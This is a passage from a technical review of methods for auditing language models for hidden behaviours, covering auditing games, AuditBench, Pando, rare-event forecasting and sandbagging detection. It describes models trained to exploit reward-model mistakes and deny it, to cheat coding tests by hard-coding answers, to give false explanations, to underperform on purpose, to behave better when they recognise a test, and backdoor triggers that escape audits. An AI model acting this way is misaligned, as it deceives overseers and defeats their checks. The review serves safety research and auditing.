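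The counting rule can make these figures too high or too low. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have a 4.9% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rule can also miss awareness that takes up little of a long reply. In the blackmail scenario, the measured rate was lower than the rate of spoken awareness because 50 random tokens from a reply of several thousand often missed the remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time.

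They tested whether the measure tracks suspicion by changing how suspicious the model should be. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone puzzling over their own lab results. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

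These checks are good evidence that the autoencoder detects a representation of testing. They are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because both changes also alter what the state contains. Rewriting a chemistry question removes the exam format, which the autoencoder can describe whether or not the model thinks anyone is evaluating it, since a real user can also paste in an exam question. Some of the descriptions that the grader counted as aware only recognised a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" for a well-known set of coding problems.

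Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation looked like an evaluation would take less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because the model could reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed while replying, and because a deceptive model might lie. They did not run the two methods side by side, which would have been a version of the comparison that Karvonen and colleagues ask for.

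In the Mythos Preview audits, the scenarios with the most unspoken awareness of being tested included shutdown threats and discoveries of unethical conduct. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between these scenarios and the others. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

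## Planted behaviours and the value of seeing inside

The internal readings in system cards are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain what a model suspected or intended. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by planting a behaviour, that is, by deliberately training it into a model. They can then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and test whether those who see the model's internals find it more often than those who don't.

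### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind with human auditors. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, which scores replies as a stand-in for human judgement. Anthropic made up 52 reward-model mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe that reward models make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes it hadn't been trained to exploit. Anthropic concluded that the model was doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours. Anthropic also trained the model never to admit this.

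Four teams investigated the model, three of them with a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with the training data answered correctly, and the fourth failed.

The winning teams all found the few documents from which the model had learned about reward models. They could then read the list of reward models' mistakes or ask the model for everything it knew about them. Other tactics gave the teams hints. When they asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the opening of a private scratchpad for it to continue, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

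The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents until it found one that responded to text about reward-model mistakes. Anthropic first thought the latents had exposed knowledge that the model was hiding. It then searched the training data with the same sentence, using an ordinary semantic search that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. This found the documents equally well, because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving.

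The SAE did better when the starting point was the odd behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for that recipe only returns more recipes. But some of the latents active while the model writes the recipe relate to reward-model mistakes. Anthropic switched these latents on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is a small example of the two-step audit, with the odd recipe as the eliciting input.

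The game can't show how much the SAE contributed overall, because only four teams took part. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance, and also notes that in real cases there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model agent as the auditor and provides 56 models for it to investigate. The main set consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 behaviours. These include always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

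Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of then training the model not to confess. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. The milder method of training against confession uses only replies from which another model has removed the confession. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

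The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and add to its system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and a run counts as a success if a classifier finds the planted behaviour among them. Ten guesses is a lot for a behaviour like flattery, which most people would list without talking to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model, with chat alone and with each of 12 extra tools.

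Five of the tools are white-box. An SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens read the model's internal states. The logit lens converts a middle layer's state into the words the model would predict if that layer were the final one. The other two tools steer the model, either towards honesty or towards the state it is in when someone has begun a confession for it. The black-box tools let the agent write the start of the model's reply, make the model write the user's message, or have it continue plain text without any chat format. Each of these three methods has a basic tool, which the agent operates directly, and an assisted one, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results. The last tool provides transcripts from Petri, the auditing agent described earlier.

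| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tricks, operated by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool matched the assisted black-box tools. The white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where success averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

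The best tool depended just as much on how the behaviour was planted. On the document-trained models, plain-text continuation with assistance found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger training. These models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour, so continuing plain text probably brings back text like their training data, which was also what the winning teams found in the 2025 game. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

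An auditor of a real model doesn't know how an unwanted behaviour got there, so they don't know which of these results applies. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

### Why useful evidence didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the behaviour, regardless of what the agent did with it. Some tools that did well by this measure didn't raise the agent's success rate, and they call the difference the tool-to-agent gap.

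One reason is that the agent used its tools too little. In two thirds of the runs that offered the hand-operated version of plain-text continuation, the agent never called it. On the document-trained models, the assisted version reliably brought out behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

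Other tools distracted the agent from better strategies. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to bad behaviours they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

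The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It also misread black-box evidence, mistaking one model's steadily rising enthusiasm in the Petri summaries for sycophancy.

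The SAE clearly helped in one case, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, whose latents led it to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with either of two assisted black-box tools (15 runs each) and with the activation oracle (14 runs). No white-box tool helped with the models that praise only Anthropic researchers. When the assisted tool had these models write user messages, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

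The three reading tools were at a disadvantage because each returned readings only from 50 fixed, general prompts about the model, so the agent couldn't apply them to a reply it had found odd. In the 2025 game, the latents were most informative on such a reply, the omelette recipe. AuditBench is therefore a good test of using internal readings to search for a behaviour, but it provides little evidence about using them after the search has succeeded, which is the second half of the pipeline.

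### A root cause without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with the 52 behaviours using an agent as the auditor, including in runs without the training data that had decided the outcome when humans played. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder or a search over training data. It won if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours were documented mistakes of reward models, for instance by naming the invented Oxford study in the training documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the natural-language autoencoder but no training data won 12 to 15% of the time. Agents with neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

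In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then ran the autoencoder on the reply. Some of its descriptions, most often those at the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both tools on general text without the planted documents. In earlier work, agents succeeded when the SAE's training data included those documents and failed when it didn't.

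The natural-language autoencoder may have a source of information besides the internal states it is given. Its two halves begin as copies of the target model, so their weights already contain what the model learned from the planted documents. The target was trained not to confess in its role as an assistant, and a copy that has learned to describe activations may no longer follow that training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe the autoencoder's training as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. One control would be to give the autoencoder states from an ordinary Haiku model writing the same recipe. If the autoencoder still mentioned reward models, the information would come from its own weights, and the result would resemble the black-box trick of making the model write the user's message.

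Knowing the right answer may also have helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where other researchers had already found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules from earlier work to credit evidence from model internals. This was reasonable because the old rules missed valid findings, but the change can only help agents that have such evidence. They matched the grader to their own judgements on 22 reports, then finalised the rules before grading all the runs.

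The training data still made the task easier when agents knew where to look. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which includes the planted documents, found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. In that setting the autoencoder helped agents connect an oddity with its cause in about one run in eight. It didn't significantly increase the number of individual oddities that agents found in any setting.

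### The elicitation confounder

Prompting alone might have produced some of the gains in these experiments. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, use the term "elicitation confounder" for cases where a researcher credits a white-box tool with a finding that better questions to the model would also have produced. A benchmark can hide this problem if its black-box auditor asks poor questions. In AuditBench, for example, the white-box tools beat chat alone on some models but did not beat the assisted black-box tools.

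Zhong and colleagues removed the confounder by controlling what the model reveals when prompted. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each model decides whether to buy a car, watch a film, or flag a request as violating a policy. The input describes the case in ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a two-field rule might accept used cars below $50,000 and new cars above that price. The fields and thresholds are random, so nobody can guess the rule from common sense.

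Zhong and colleagues varied how the models explain their decisions. One group learned to add a truthful reason to each decision, such as "yes, because condition = Used and price < 50,000". A second group learned to give false reasons, based on a different rule that uses none of the real rule's fields. The third group learned only the decisions. Three kinds of decision, four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation, with 20 models for each combination, made 720 models. Each had to reproduce its rule with over 95% accuracy to qualify.

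The auditor gets ten random cases with the model's decisions and, in some conditions, one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of the model's decisions on the new cases that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The black-box alternative to a tool is to start the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue for ten tokens.

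### Which tools beat ten examples

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
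| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explains itself truthfully, asking it matches or beats every tool. The 2.4-point lead over relevance patching is within the margin of error. When the model gives no explanations or false ones, ordinary gradients and relevance patching raise the score by about 3 to 5 points over the ten examples alone. Ordinary gradients measure how strongly the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" responds to each word of the input. Relevance patching does the same with a modified backward pass. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which builds a graph of how latents influence one another and the answer, give no reliable gain. Seven of their nine scores are below the score for the examples alone.

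The gradient methods are better at finding the right fields than these accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in the auditor's rule with the real ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are right with the share of right fields that are named. The score was 61.6% without explanations and 78.4% with relevance patching. For rules with four fields, it rose by 22.7 points, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, not far above guessing. A four-field tree has 15 branching points, each with its own threshold, and ten examples are too few to determine them. The advantage was largest, about ten points, when the auditor had only three examples, and it shrank as the number of examples grew.

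False explanations misled the auditor that relied on them. It named a field from the false explanation in its rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Its accuracy also fell below that of an auditor with no explanations. The white-box tools didn't cause this error.

### What the tools read

Zhong and colleagues explain the failures by separating two kinds of information in a model's internal states. One is what the model represents about the task, such as the text mentioning a car's price, and the other is which fields determine its decision. For 80 of the car models, they scored each field by how strongly a tool pointed to it, then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which field it was and how much on whether the rule used it.

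For relevance patching, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field explained a further 56%. The corresponding figures were 5% and 19% for ordinary gradients, 47% and 2% for the logit lens, and 33% and 0.2% for one of the SAE methods. The gradient scores predicted whether a field was in the rule with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for each of the ten fields, while the SAE scores were at chance.

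One car-buying model decides to buy whenever the car is second-hand. Relevance patching ranked the car's condition first among the ten fields. An SAE method filtered for car-related latents returned some for an item's condition, along with others for BMW, car models and vehicle safety. These latents would be active on almost any car advertisement, so the auditor couldn't tell which of them the decision depended on. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness when they picked latents by activity alone. Ranking latents by gradient didn't solve the problem here, because the descriptions of the top-ranked latents almost never mentioned the fields.

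This diagnosis supports gradient attribution over reading tools, but the experiment also favours gradients because the auditor knows which output to explain and can compute a gradient from it. An auditor in the 2025 game or in AuditBench doesn't know what the bad output is, so it can't compute that gradient until a search finds the output.

An auditor who can query the model freely could also find the fields by editing prompts, for instance by changing a car from used to new and checking whether the decision flips. Zhong and colleagues determined the correct fields similarly, by changing each field at random 10,000 times and checking whether the model's answer changed. Their auditors couldn't do this because they had only ten randomly chosen cases. This restriction helps isolate what access to the model's internals adds, but in most audits a few more prompts are easier to get than a gradient.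 Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as the obvious next step.

To test whether more effort would get more out of the internals, an AI coding agent spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the auditor. It kept relevance patching, improved the prompts and formatting, and discarded more than 45 attempts with SAE latents, attention weights and other signals. The best version beat plain relevance patching by one to two points, mostly within the margin of error.

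### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the gain from any tool. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Acc is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that W reveals about the model's answer beyond D, V and the new case itself. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

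The proof starts with a predictor who thinks "yes" has probability p. They pick the likelier answer and are right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool changes the probability to p′, the expected gain is at most the average size of the change, |p′ − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, that change is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the new and old predictions. KL averages to I over all cases and tool outputs, and the square root is concave, so the expected gain is at most √(I/2).

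A gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy requires √(I/2) to be at least 0.05, so I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. That is under 1% of the 0.69 nats in a fair yes-or-no question, but it is often not enough. Suppose the black-box evidence leaves the predictor with a 0.50 probability of "yes", and the tool moves it to 0.55 or 0.45, equally often. The tool supplies 0.00501 nats and accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, almost the most that the limit allows. Now suppose the evidence leaves the predictor at 0.75 and the tool moves it to 0.80 or 0.70, equally often. The tool supplies more information, about 0.0067 nats, but the predictor answers "yes" either way, so its accuracy stays at 75%. A tool can therefore reveal information about a model without improving predictions, and a null result doesn't prove that the tool's output is uninformative.

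The theorem covers an ideal predictor, but the experiment measured GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, which can also gain from a tool that only helps them use the evidence they already have. The study tested a simple program that doesn't look inside the model. It assumes the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among random trees consistent with the ten examples. It reached 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for relevance patching. A better black-box predictor therefore closes half of the gap in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Real auditors rarely know the form of the rule in advance, and the program was clearly worse than relevance patching at naming the fields. Even so, part of the 3 to 5 points probably reflects the weakness of the language model auditor.

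The experiment also doesn't quite measure the quantity in the theorem. Auditors with a white-box tool didn't see the model's explanation, so the study compares the tool and the explanation as alternatives. For models that explain themselves truthfully, the useful comparison would be between the explanation alone and the explanation plus the tool. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. The explanations reached only 81.8%, perhaps because ten tokens are too few to state a rule with several fields, so a tool may still have been able to help.

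### Planted and natural behaviours

How much these results reveal about ordinary models depends on whether planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think planted behaviours are easier to find. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal states, so that even simple tools can recover the subject of the training. A behaviour that emerges over the whole of training may leave no such trace. The AuditBench results fit this explanation, since the tools worked best on models trained on documents that describe the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' null result on naturally occurring behaviours is also what we would expect if the earlier successes depended partly on such traces.

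Zhong and colleagues argue that if most tools don't beat ten examples in a small model with a clean rule and labelled fields, they are unlikely to work on harder, real cases. This argument is strong for methods that should find any cause of a decision, but weaker for SAEs. SAEs are trained on general text, so they have latents for concepts that text discusses often, and a random rule about seat numbers and mileage matches none of them. Misalignment from bad advice appears to be different, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that a latent for outrage and provocation, in an autoencoder for a far larger model, could induce it. An unwanted behaviour could therefore be easier for an SAE to find than Pando's rules if it builds on a familiar concept, but would otherwise be just as hard.

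Zhong and colleagues used a model with two billion parameters because it's quick to train and good SAEs for it already exist. A larger model might represent its decision rules more distinctly, or it might spread them over more components. Their study provides no evidence on which is true, and neither does AuditBench, whose main results also come from one base model.

Training the planted models not to confess also makes them artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues did this because most document-trained models otherwise confessed readily, and Anthropic did the same with its model. An auditor of a real system meets models that may hide a bad behaviour without having been deliberately trained to, models that would describe it if asked, and models that have no knowledge of it. Only the first kind resembles the test models. Prompting has an obvious advantage on the second kind. On the third, the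 behaviour may not appear in the model's words or explicit concepts, so gradients and prompt edits may be the only tools with anything to measure.

### Scoring the auditing agents

Most of these tests now use a language model as the auditor, which introduces its own errors. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains what individual attention heads and MLP layers do in a given task. They compared its explanations with those published by human researchers for six tasks. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but closer inspection weakened that conclusion in several ways.

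The model had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses. In other tasks, it could infer the answer from superficial cues without using its experiments. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component, but a version that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. A score for the final answer alone doesn't show whether an agent worked out the mechanism or recognised the task.

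The reference answers were also unreliable. Earlier work described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the head more accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label. Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need human reference answers, based on whether components with the same description can replace one another in the model.

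The experiments on planted behaviours have reliable reference answers because the researchers know what they trained. They differ in how well they prevent the auditor from recalling those answers from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it didn't know about the paper on the 2025 game. That precaution will stop working as newer models are trained on texts that describe the game and the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. Pando's rules are random, and anyone can generate new ones, so an agent can't recall them.

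Guessing is harder to rule out. An agent that uses a tool and reports the right behaviour may have relied on its general knowledge of what researchers like to plant. Zhong and colleagues control for this by giving every auditor the same ten examples and changing only the tool's output. In AuditBench, the equivalent check is the run with chat alone. A stricter check would give the agent a tool's output from a different planted model. Any drop in its success rate would measure how far the agent had relied on the tool, and no drop would mean the tool had contributed nothing specific.

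## When the search finds nothing

Without an eliciting input the auditor has nothing to patch, so a failed search also blocks the second half of the pipeline.

A search can find nothing for several reasons, and the auditor sees the same clean transcripts in each case. The model may lack the behaviour. It may show the behaviour too rarely for the search to find it, or only when the input contains a trigger that the search never tried, such as a password or a date. Or it may recognise the search as a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

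### What zero hits can prove

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 requests at random from real use, samples one reply to each, and finds no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in a share p of uses, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000

which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. For n clean draws the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Over ten million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 cases. To bring the bound down to one case in ten million uses, the auditor would need 30 million clean draws.

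The bound also assumes a perfect grader and independent draws. If the grader detects only 60% of failures, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000. An auditor who samples 100 replies to each of 100 requests also has 10,000 replies, but they provide far less evidence. If 1% of requests reliably elicit the behaviour, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an adaptive search, such as GCG or an investigator model, which chooses each attempt based on earlier ones and mostly tries inputs that users would never write. Ten thousand failed attempts are therefore not a sample of ordinary use. They may be weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, if they all vary one bad idea, or strong evidence, if the search nearly always finds a behaviour that exists.

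An auditor can estimate whether the behaviour is absent or the search missed it by running the same search on models with planted behaviours. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, the agent that could only chat found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. If the real behaviour were equally hard to find, one failed run would lower the probability to about 14%, since 0.2 × 0.645 / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) = 0.14. If the search succeeded 90% of the time, one failed run would lower it to about 2%. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

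A trigger that is missing from the sample causes a different problem. If only one request in a billion contains a certain password, 10,000 clean draws still give a correct bound on the average failure rate, but that bound is little help against an attacker who knows the password and can send it every time. A trigger such as "the year is 2028" would be absent from every request an auditor samples in 2026 and could then appear in every request two years later. Someone who controls a model's training can also build in a trigger that no known search method finds.

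### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that doesn't elicit a behaviour on one attempt may still elicit it once in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these low probabilities to predict failures that a small evaluation doesn't show. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. When the behaviour is one fixed harmful sentence, the model's word probabilities give p in a single pass, however small it is.

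The method looks at the prompts with the highest p in a small evaluation and estimates how high p will go in a larger set. It first converts each p to a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share of prompts above a high score falls off along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the most effective prompt by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth most effective has a p of 1 in 10,000 and the most effective has a p of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters. The most effective of 10,000 prompts should then have a −log p of 2.25, or a p of about 0.6%, and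 the most effective of 100,000 should have a −log p of about 1.7, or a p of about 2%. In this example, no prompt in the evaluation works more than once in 1,000 attempts, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100 times as many prompts will include one that works about once in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72%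 of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

These results use the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also forecast how many ordinary system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve.

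The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test users who adapt to the model's refusals, and their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations. They expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale. The method also can't anticipate a hidden trigger, because prompts without the trigger have low scores for reasons unrelated to it, and ranking them doesn't help predict what the trigger would do.

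An auditor could also use near misses for patching. The measure m in the patching formula can be the log-probability of the harmful reply, which differs between prompts even when the model never writes that reply. The auditor could take the prompt with the highest p and a similar prompt with a much lower p, then look for the states that account for the gap. This is a weaker contrast than a real failure, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing's warning about replies the model would almost never give applies to it.

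### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton proposed estimating how often rare outputs occur as a research problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular one, over random inputs from a known source, when this happens too rarely for sampling to find a single case.

One approach, importance sampling, corrects for the selection bias of a search. It draws inputs from an altered source in which the output is more common, then scales down each hit by how much the alteration favoured that input. If the altered source produces an input 1,000 times as often as the original, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other approach records the model's final internal states on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to states that would produce the target token, without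 searching for inputs that lead to those states.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests. Across eight kinds of input text, its average loss was 2.2 to 3.3, depending on the variant and the test, compared with 3.8 to 4.9 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 to 6.9 for guessing the same value every time.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find problems with both the methods and Wu and Hilton's comparison of them. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often fails as the search does, finding no input that produces the token, and so returns an estimate of exactly zero. It also needs the exact probability of each input under the original source, which is unknown for real users' messages. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities,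 which an auditor wouldn't have.

The best of the extrapolation methods splits each internal state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand runs give a million artificial states. The method tends to overestimate rare events because it assumes that the two pieces vary independently, which isn't quite true.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, so that a probability of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. The method starts with a population of ordinary internal states and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then makes varied but still plausible copies of these, and repeats the process until some of them produce the token. When over- and underestimates counted equally, this was more accurate than the recombination method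 in one-layer and four-layer models, and the two nearly tied in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could come out ahead because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor may well prefer.

This work is still far from an audit, because the models have at most four layers and the target is a single token that the researcher names in advance. An estimate based on internal states can also be wrong if no real input produces the states it counts.

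### Models that underperform on purpose

A dangerous-capability test looks for an ability, such as breaking into computers, and a poor score is a null result. A model that hides its ability in such tests is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors can detect this. A red team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, but some had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

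In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal states. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
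| Oak | Sandbags on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Its phase-one report recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities because, to win, it had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

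The black-box methods misled the team the most. Reading transcripts gave no sign that anything was wrong with Cedar, and it made harmless models look like sandbaggers. Yew was a small, weak model padded with layers that do nothing to make it look larger, so the team expected more of it and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. Changing the prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

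Probes for deception did better. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the trusted comparison model across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But the habits of two other models also raised the probes' scores. The team couldn't separate those false alarms from a real signal and didn't trust the probes enough to base its answers on them. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary chats, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious latents, but they couldn't say whether a team that didn't know the answers would have won using the autoencoders.

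Training worked best. The blue team fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem. This brought the sandbaggers up to their full ability, and Cedar's gains on each test roughly matched how much it had been holding back. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, where Oak would have gained 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept accusing it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging before a test, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging. Training on a different task from the one where the model sandbags worked only if the sandbagging was broad, and training a model not to refuse had no effect.

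The researchers trained the sandbaggers to underperform directly. A model that underperforms as part of a plan may be easier to catch because it may reason about the plan in writing, or harder to catch because it may resist the training. One blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are also too few to estimate detection rates.

An auditor who knows what a right answer looks like can restore a hidden ability by training the model on one correct demonstration. This is riskier for harmful behaviour, because a model that misbehaves after training on a harmful demonstration may have learned the behaviour from it. Where training does bring out an ability, the auditor can patch between the versions before and after training, since they answer the same prompt differently. Haseeb and Tahir used this kind of pair for misaligned models.

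### Steering without a target

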